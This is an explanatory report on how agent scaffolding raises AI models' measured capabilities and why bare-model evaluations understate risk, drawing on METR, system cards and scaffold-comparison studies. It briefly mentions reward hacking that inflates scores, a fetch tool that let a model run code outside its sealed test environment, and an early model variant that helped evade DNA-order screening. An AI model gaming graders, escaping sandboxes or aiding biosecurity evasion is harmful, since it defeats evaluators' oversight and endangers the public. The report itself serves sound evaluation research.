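# Why evaluations of bare AI models understate risk once agent scaffolding is added

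## Models, scaffolds and what an evaluation measures

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, its staff and outside testers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks and questions meant to show what the model can do and how it behaves. The release evaluation is the set of tests the developer uses to decide whether to release the model.

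People increasingly use AI models inside other software. A bare model receives a prompt and returns a reply, with no tools and no loop. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model plus its scaffold. An agent can finish work that the same model cannot finish bare, so a test of the bare model may understate the harm the agent could do. Studies disagree about how large the difference is, partly because they compare different things.

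### One bug, with and without a loop

Suppose an online shop's program charges tax twice on some orders. A programmer using a bare model pastes in the function that computes the total, describes the fault and asks for a correction. The model returns a rewritten function. The only code it has is what the programmer pasted, and it cannot run that code. If the second charge comes from another file, the model has to guess at the cause. The programmer copies the new function into the program, tests it, and writes another prompt if it fails.

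An agent starts from the same request, but the scaffold's opening prompt also lists commands the model can use. The model first outputs a command to run the shop's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the result (one failure) to the text so far, and calls the model again with the longer text. The model then outputs a command to search the whole project for "tax", which finds a line in the shipping code that the programmer never mentioned. Its next commands are to edit that line and rerun the tests. A refund test now fails because the refund code relied on the faulty line. After another edit and test run, everything passes, and the model outputs a message that the work is finished.

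At each step the model still only turned text into text. The scaffold carried out the requests and returned the results, so a wrong guess showed up in time to be corrected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from an independent testing organisation, similarly describes a typical task lasting several hours as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

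The simplest loop in common use comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a thought, requests an action, reads the resulting observation and begins again. At step t, the model receives the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains the observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an element of L that has no effect outside the model and returns no observation, so it only adds to the context for the next step. For question answering, the three actions in A were to search Wikipedia for a page, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, and finish with an answer. The scaffold stopped the loop after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another.

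The loop did not always help. With Google's PaLM-540B model, it beat reasoning without actions at checking facts (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). In one frequent kind of failure, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed performance in tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found no benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an explanation of why models plan well, but it matters less for the loop itself, because a model without a search action cannot fetch a page however good its prompt is.

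### What a scaffold contains

Modern scaffolds contain much more than three actions and a step limit. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared agents' scores across many scaffolds, list many parts, which fall under five headings. The stopping rule, which every loop needs, is a sixth heading.

- Tools, such as a command line, a file editor, web search or a connection to another service.
- Instructions: the standing prompt, a demand to plan before acting, and prewritten guides to particular kinds of job.
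- Context and memory handling. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long job the scaffold settles which earlier output to keep, which to shorten and what to store for later.
- Calls to other models. One agent may hand parts of the job to others, or several may work side by side and exchange messages.
- Selection among several attempts. The scaffold can run a task many times and keep the best result or the majority answer, and it can ask the model to criticise its own draft.
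- A stopping rule, which ends the run when the model declares itself finished or when it has used up its steps, time or tokens.

Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. They are the usual unit for test-time compute, which is the computing a model uses while it works on a task. A token budget is an evaluator's limit on the number of tokens. The tools in the list are examples of affordances, which are anything that lets a system affect the world, including tools, permissions, accounts, money and other agents.

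### Tests with tools and tests without

Leading evaluators already test agents, so "bare" is often a matter of degree. METR combines the model with a scaffold and tries the pair on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a suitable scaffold (options include ReAct and the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex) and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, up to a token and time limit. From the results, METR computes a time horizon for the model and scaffold together. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR fits a logistic curve for the probability of success against the time human experts need, and reads off where the curve crosses the chosen rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks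 are, and the agent may finish them in much less than two hours.

Release documents mix the two kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes the following.

| Test | Task | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists | Once with reasoning alone; once with web search, page fetching and code execution |
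| Chartography | 100 tasks on specialised charts | Once without tools; once with a container holding the image and standard software libraries, plus a cropping tool |
| ArXivMath | 49 research-level mathematics problems | Once without tools; once with them |
| CritPT-Corrected | 71 problems in theoretical physics | With tools |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 engineering and scientific tasks on a command line | Inside Claude Code |
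| ProgramBench | Rebuilding programs from their compiled form and documentation | Inside a scaffold named mini-swe-agent; also with teams of agents |
| Biological and chemical red teaming | Experts and non-experts probe the model for help with weapons | Generally with web search and research tools |

On benchmarks that Anthropic ran both with and without tools, tools doubled one score (Chartography, 42.6% to 86.2%) and hardly changed another (ArXivMath, 91.3% to 93.9%). Even the runs without tools were far from minimal. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model could reason at length before it answered, under a cap of a million tokens. The term "bare" can also mislead. The Terminal-Bench scores come from Claude Code in "bare mode", a setting of that scaffold that still gives the model a command line and an agent loop.

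Evaluators used scaffolding in the tests in the lower half of the table, but their scaffolds, budgets and permissions may differ from those that users will have later.

### Why a score is a lower bound

An agent that repairs the tax bug has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, the scaffold may have ended the run one step too early, or the test software may have crashed. Let S(m, s, b) be the score of model m in scaffold s with token budget b. The model's ability is the highest value of S over every scaffold and budget. An evaluator tries only a few combinations of scaffold and budget, so the best score they find may understate the model's ability but cannot exceed it.

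Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability an evaluation measured and the ability the same model shows under better conditions. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to know a system's maximum ability should run the model in several scaffolds and take the best result.

Small changes in test conditions can affect a model's score. FrontierCode, a programming test in the same Anthropic document, fails any solution that changes a file outside the scope of the task. When Fable 5.1 reasoned for longer, it met more of the criteria for correct code, but its overall score fell because it also made more small edits that the task had not requested. An added instruction to be brief reduced those edits, but Anthropic published the scores without it to keep the official test unchanged. That is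 reasonable for comparing models, but it makes the scores a poor measure of the most the model can do. Refusals also lowered scores in several of the biology tests, and Anthropic took some of its figures from an earlier snapshot of the model that lacked the training to decline harmful requests, though that snapshot still refused occasionally.

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if its successes are genuine. A model may find the answers online, have seen them in training or exploit a flaw in the grading (reward hacking), and any of these makes the score too high. METR uses software to search its runs for reward hacking, and several people then check the suspicious ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. For ArXivMath, it could not rule out that some of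 the source papers were in the training data. A published score can therefore be too low or too high, and calling it a lower bound assumes that the evaluator has removed the false successes.

A developer can allow for the elicitation gap in advance by keeping a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the level the developer considers dangerous. It can also respond afterwards if its policy names a reassessment trigger, which is an event, such as the addition of a new tool, that requires a new risk assessment.

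### Ability, safety behaviour and risk

The points above concern ability. A model's safety behaviour, meaning what it is inclined to do or refuse, can change completely while its ability stays high. The testing group SecureBio saw this in November 2026, when it received several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external biological filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The model remained highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

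The lower-bound argument does not carry over to safety behaviour. A refusal rate measured in conversation could rise or fall when the same model works as an agent, and there is no "true" refusal rate that a better scaffold would reveal. Developers therefore run separate tests for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one group of safety tests on difficult conversations and another on agents, which scores the agent's actions as well as its final reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's behaviour in Claude Code and while operating a computer, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

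Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends on a model's ability and safety behaviour, the safeguards around it, its affordances and the people who use it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and so the same ability. Anthropic gives general users the version with more safeguards and limits direct access to the other to vetted people and organisations, because the version with fewer safeguards would be riskier to give to a stranger. Some official statements of ability already include access as a condition. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

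### Four changes under one name

"Adding scaffolding" can mean four different changes, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Unlike the model given the pasted function, the agent that runs the shop's tests has tools. Adding tools suits a controlled experiment because the same model can attempt the same questions with and without them, as in the chart test.

Replacing one competent scaffold with another is a smaller change. Both can run the tests, though one may handle long files better. The evidence comes from benchmarks that researchers have run with several scaffolds, and the results depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured most of their effects against a general-purpose scaffold that already had tools, and they note that many of the alternatives would have shown much larger gains over a baseline without tool calls. A study that finds little difference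 between two good scaffolds therefore provides almost no evidence about the value of tools.

Raising the token budget lets the same agent make more attempts, such as forty repairs instead of four. Evaluators plot the score against tokens or cost and look for where the curve flattens. In practice, a larger budget is hard to separate from a change of scaffold, because some of the specialised scaffolds in the Gundlach data improved accuracy only by using many more tokens, and five agents on one job usually use more tokens than one.

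The last change is from a test environment to real access. The agent that worked on a copy of the shop's code in a sealed container now has the live server, the customer records and the payment account. Its score on the bug might not change, but a mistake or a malicious instruction can now do much more harm. Benchmarks are a weak guide to this risk, and most of the evidence comes from incidents and from monitoring agents in use. A test environment can also give a model more real access than the evaluator intended. In internal testing before its runs of Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a tool for fetching web pages, if it accepted any address, let a model use public web services to run its own code outside the sealed environment and send arbitrary web requests. The company switched to a tool that opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

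## Experiments that give the same model tools and an agent loop

A bare model can use only its training and the text in its prompt. It has to work out 48,317 × 6,092 digit by digit in text, and it can only guess yesterday's exchange rate. With a calculator or a search engine, the model instead has to recognise what is missing, write a correct request and read the result. The loop then adds feedback, such as the failed refund test in the tax example.

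### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error left uncorrected ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose the model notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of getting it right. A step then ends correctly with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988, and the whole job succeeds 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79% of the time. In general, for n steps, a success rate p per step and a share d of errors noticed, the chance of success is

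P = [p + (1 − p) · d · p]ⁿ

| Steps | Success per step | No correction | 80% of errors noticed, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 79% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 81% |

Correction adds less than four points to the success rate on a single step, but over 100 steps it raises the rate from near zero to about 30%. A better model gains less from correction at a given length (14 points instead of 43 at 20 steps), but the gain grows again as tasks get longer. A test of short questions can therefore show almost no benefit from a loop that greatly improves results on long tasks.

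The formula overstates the benefit of the loop because it assumes a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A model that misunderstands a software library will probably repeat its mistake, as PaLM-540B did in the ReAct experiments when it kept repeating the same thought and action. If a retry works only half the time, the 20-step job succeeds 54% of the time instead of 79%.

Anthropic built a coding agent around an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each checked by people to make sure it can be solved. In one typical run, the model looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the source code and ran the script again to see whether the fault was gone. That run took 12 steps, and some others took more than 100.

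Anthropic's engineers raised the success rate per step by redesigning the tools. The model sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another directory, so they made the editing tool require full paths. To make errors easier to notice, they had the tool replace a piece of text only if it matched exactly one place in the file, and otherwise return an error message so that the model could try again. The model got no such message when its solution failed the hidden tests that decided the score, and it often wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. Anthropic also found that the upgraded model corrected itself more often than older ones, so the share of errors a model notices depends on its training as well as on the scaffold.

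### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz of facts may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on one scale. They ran no experiments of their own. Instead they reviewed published results for techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted the techniques into five types:

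- Tools, such as a web browser or a calculator that the model learns to use.
- Prompting, which changes the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding, in the narrow sense of programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Agents come under this heading.
- Solution choice, which means generating several answers and picking one.
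- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, a short further round of training.

Everything on the list except data can be part of a scaffold in the broader sense, though several of the techniques also needed some fine-tuning.

The common scale is the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how much more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

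Toolformer's developers fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar, at about 0.1% of the cost of its original training. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer (3.1 × 10²³ operations versus 1.5 × 10²²). Because the smaller model did better, they recorded a gain of more than 20. On another group of question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute, for a gain of more than 7. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translator.

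Toolformer gained from lookup and calculation tools. The review's best example of an agent loop is Language Agent Tree Search, a scaffold in which the model tries several actions, sees the results, reflects on failures and explores the more promising branches. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times as much compute, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. The scaffold used about 80 times the usual test-time compute, since it could explore eight levels of five candidates each and call the model twice per candidate.

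Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and many exceeded 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, also titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives the range as 5 to 20 at the top of the page and 5 to 30 further down. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for risk because people who could never afford to train a leading model can still afford to improve an existing one.

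The measure has serious weaknesses, which Davidson and colleagues discuss. A large gain can mean that the technique is good or that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, their method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they regard some of the estimates in that group as implausibly high. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. The Toolformer estimate compares models from different families, so some of the difference may come from their designs or training data. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they re-estimated the benefit of step-by-step prompting with newer models. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the total.

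The compute-equivalent gain is undefined for some of the things agents can do. One agent in the review used copies of GPT-4 to search the web, plan a synthesis from a one-line request and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. No bare model of any size can drive laboratory equipment, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. New abilities of this kind are the ones that most concern people who assess risk. On tasks that a bare model can attempt, the review is good evidence that tools greatly helped models trained between about 2020 and 2023, but its individual figures are rough.

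### How much of an agent's ability comes from training

Tools are of little use to a model that has not learned to use them. In March 2024, METR published an experiment that separated the effect of having tools from the effect of learning to use them. It tested a series of increasingly strong agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large the safety margin recommended in its evaluation protocol should be.

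The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were practical, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service or copying the behaviour of a simple online game. Others were hard science questions or numerical estimates. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

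Even the weakest agent had a basic scaffold with tools for running commands and Python code. Its model was GPT-4 after initial training, before OpenAI had taught it to follow instructions. METR added a demonstration of agent behaviour to the prompt, and the agent solved 5% of the tasks. METR then kept the basic scaffold and replaced the model with the versions OpenAI had released in March and June 2023 after further training. The June version solved 30%.

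From then on, METR kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's built-in format for requesting tools and added tools for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the final version, which reached a 38% success rate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
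|---|---|
| GPT-4 before further training, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and action selection | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training therefore added about 26 points (before rounding), roughly as much as METR's best scaffold gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the work had no effect. If the two margins of error are independent, the gain is 8 points plus or minus about 8.5, a range that just includes zero but also includes a gain of 16.

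The experiment gives a strong reason to test a model after its developer has trained it to act as an agent. An evaluator who tested only the early version of GPT-4, even with a command line and a working loop, would have missed most of what the model could do a few months later. The arithmetic of long tasks supports the same conclusion, because a loop cannot make up for a model that gets most steps wrong and does not detect its errors.

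METR's results also count against the idea that a clever scaffold alone can make a competently trained model far more dangerous. METR put considerable effort into improving its scaffold and gained little. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

METR listed reasons its numbers could be too high or too low. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the early model, which may have made the effect of training look too large, and they chose tasks at a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents. The numbers could be too low because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, left several obvious techniques untried, and did not focus the tasks on dangerous abilities, where easy improvements might remain. METR expected "substantial headroom". The results also depend on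 the mix of tasks. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, and such tasks often need fewer steps than repairing a server, so a better loop has less to correct.

### One model, three scores

A year later, another experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold, a condition they called low elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use it, which they called high elicitation, it solved 62.2%.

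The 29-point difference is between a plain scaffold and a highly tuned one. The agent with the plain scaffold, which scored 33%, already had tools, so the difference doesn't measure the value of adding them. Pimpale and colleagues gave this agent two command shells, one for Bash and one for Python, and a tool for viewing and editing files. It ran in a loop, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens per problem. They report that leading scaffolds usually gave the model more affordances or more test-time compute, and often contained knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing a test and trying again.

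Anthropic's coding agent falls between the two. With one prompt and two tools, a command line and an editor, it reached 49%. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) lists Anthropic's leaderboard entry under the 22 October 2024 version of the model, the same version that scored 33%. So two simple scaffolds with similar tools differed by 16 points on the same model and benchmark. One likely cause is the message limit. Anthropic let the model continue until it decided it had finished or ran out of context, and many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns. An agent limited to 50 messages could not have completed those runs. Anthropic's careful tool descriptions may explain some of the rest.

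A better scaffold seemed to add 29 points here and only 8 in METR's experiment, partly because METR compared its own agents on held-out tasks, while the 62.2% was the best result from many teams who could adapt their scaffolds to a public benchmark. Repairing software is also a long task with many chances to recover from a mistake. The 29-point gain is a fair estimate of what a determined group could get out of that model on a familiar kind of task, but a poor estimate of what a new scaffold would add to an arbitrary job. Starace (2026) points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that it rests on a single pairing of model and benchmark.

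The gap affects forecasts of when a dangerous ability will arrive if they are based on evaluation scores. Using only the simple scaffold's results, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. When they added the best public results, the date moved to about March 2026. The January 2028 forecast was more than a year and a half too late. R&D World (2026), drawing on developers' release documents, lists scores of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, though these reflect better models as well as better scaffolds.

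On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench. A small measured gap may therefore only reflect a lack of work on scaffolds.

### Current models with and without tools

The cleanest recent comparisons come from developers, who sometimes run one model on the same test with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam has the longest series of these paired scores. R&D World collected four of the pairs below from release documents, and Vellum, a software vendor, took the pairs for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's launch table. The scores on CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts in scientific papers, come from jc-aiwiki's notes on one of Anthropic's system cards.

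| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |
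| | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 4.6 |

Tools helped every model on both tests, but modestly, and in general they helped the stronger models less. This is partly because a model that already answers more questions has fewer left to gain, but that isn't the full explanation, since tools cut GPT-5.5's failures on Humanity's Last Exam by about 18% and Fable 5.1's by only about 10%. The models had also not reached the limit of the test at around 65%, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools for that newer model.

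A more likely explanation is that the stronger models need the tools less, because they know more facts without searching and can reason at length and catch some of their own errors before answering. The test also gives the model little feedback. A search may supply a missing fact, but the model gets no sign that its final answer is wrong, as it would if it ran a program that crashed.

"With tools" covers several changes. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, hugobowne describes a setup for Mythos Preview that included search, code execution, and a system that condensed the context every 50,000 tokens and let a run continue to three million. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from a larger compute budget.

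Tools helped least on ArXivMath and most on Chartography, where they doubled the score of Anthropic's September model, probably because the cropping tool can enlarge part of a dense chart. Even this advantage may be temporary, since Fable 5.2 achieved without tools much of what Fable 5.1 had needed them to do. In its launch table for Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, against 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

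Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate scaffold to play Pokémon, with extra tools and game data such as maps. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 played through Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. Aids that developers build for one generation of models can become unnecessary for the next. This supports METR's emphasis on training, and it means an elicitation gap measured on an old model is weak evidence of the gap on a new one.

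Developers publish such pairs only for tests that a bare model can take, and most of those tests consist of self-contained questions, so the pairs do not show that tools now matter little. The newest launch tables do not include such pairs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports Humanity's Last Exam only with tools (57.2%) and ScreenSpot-Pro, a computer-use benchmark, only without them (92.7%). Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 also gives one condition for each test.

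Many of the tests closest to serious harm have no version without tools. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. While OpenAI was running a version of ExploitBench based on recent flaws, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A bare model might describe such an attack, but it could not run it against the software, see why it failed and try again. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another on the same tasks, which requires no bare-model baseline, but they found little data for doing so.

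## Experiments that replace one scaffold with another

In 2026 many researchers made the comparisons that Davidson and colleagues had found lacking. Some found that changing only the scaffold moved success rates by more than 20 percentage points, while others could not distinguish its effect from chance. Differences in cost ranged from almost nothing to a factor of about 100.

Nearly all the scaffolds in these experiments give the model tools, so the experiments test how much the other differences between scaffolds matter. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds that programmers use in their daily work. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only one tool, a command line, and sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode sends about 7,000 and Claude Code about 16,600, partly because both add separate tools for reading, searching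 and editing files. They also condense the record of a job when it grows too long, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops once the record exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once.

### A gap of up to 28 points on general-assistant tasks

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with tasks that require web browsing, reading attached files and reasoning over several steps. Starace took 53 tasks from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each task for every combination of five models and three scaffolds. One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles, dividing the task into parts, carrying them out with tools, and reviewing progress to decide whether to finish or revise. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

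The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures leave out runs spoiled by a software fault, and the last column counts those runs as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, spoiled runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
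| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

At Level 2, Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the questions correctly in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct. Some runs were spoiled because Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that its client library could not read. This fault mainly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds. Excluding the spoiled runs is fair if the fault occurred at random, but it came from a tool for fetching web pages, so it may have affected the questions that needed the most research, which were probably harder than average. For Opus, a gap of 14 to 28 points is a safer estimate than 28.

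The ReAct baseline also had different tools. All three scaffolds had a command line and Python, but ReAct had a browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects a change of tools as well as a change of loop. Opus performed almost equally well with the two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools. In Starace's regression, their advantages over ReAct were 1.20 and 1.29 on the log-odds scale. Much of the 28-point difference may come from the search tool.

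The design of the loop did matter for other models. Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, reaching 86.0% at Level 2, compared with 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater with the same tools. Planner-then-executor also cost about half as much per correct answer ($0.23 against $0.41). But it was the worst design for Haiku, whose Level 1 accuracy was only 22.6%, far below its results in the other two.

Starace turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A model that reasons at length before it acts already does some planning unprompted, so structured scaffolds might add less to models as people normally use them. Structured scaffolds did seem to help agents recover from errors. At Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and reached a correct answer in 38% of the attempts that included a tool error. Planner-Actor-Rater agents averaged about nine calls and reached a correct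 answer in 57% of such attempts.

### Accuracy at a given price

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public record of agents' accuracy and cost on benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. It typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues used its results for 18 models to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation.

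They first predicted accuracy from only the benchmark and the price of the run, which together accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold to the regression improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, a model in a specialised scaffold matched its accuracy in the general one for about a hundredth of the cost. By their estimate, the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving that large is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

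The regression holds price fixed, so its result applies to accuracy at a given price and does not show that scaffolds matter more than models for success regardless of price. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed success alone in 29,923 attempts from the same leaderboard and could not tell which contributed more, with the odds about even. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark, and scaffolds built for one benchmark may do badly on others. The hundredfold figure is therefore credible as an extreme case but a poor guide to what an ordinary change of scaffold saves.

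### Comparisons that found little effect on success

In February 2026, METR reported that two commercial coding products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did not give significantly longer time horizons than the scaffolds it usually uses. Sceptics had suspected that the products would give much longer horizons because they have had far more engineering. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct and its own Triframe, which before every action has one copy of the model advise, several propose actions and several rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favours neither scaffold. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, which points towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

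METR had given Opus 8 million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. Transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no advantage because their makers design them for a programmer who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering further help when no user was present. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a model that might suit Codex better. It doubted that using this model would more than double the horizon, though a doubling would be a large effect.

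The test used strong baselines, since METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. It is evidence against the claim that an off-the-shelf product would easily beat METR's published time horizons. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds built for a particular kind of task.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

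| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Success differed by at most 8 points, and token use by a factor of about 40. The success result needs caution because Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same standing prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds, and because 50 tasks were too few to detect a moderate effect. The token gap is probably overstated. For Qwen, Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or some 700 for each of its 18 turns, which is very little for an agent that has to send the model the history of the job at every turn. Goose reports only a single total, and Vats and Golev list differences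 in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

With both models, the scaffolds also failed in different ways. Agents in Goose tended to stop when stuck, those in OpenHands sometimes submitted wrong solutions, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. Success rates do not distinguish stopping from submitting a plausible error, but a user who cannot check the work would much rather have an agent that stops.

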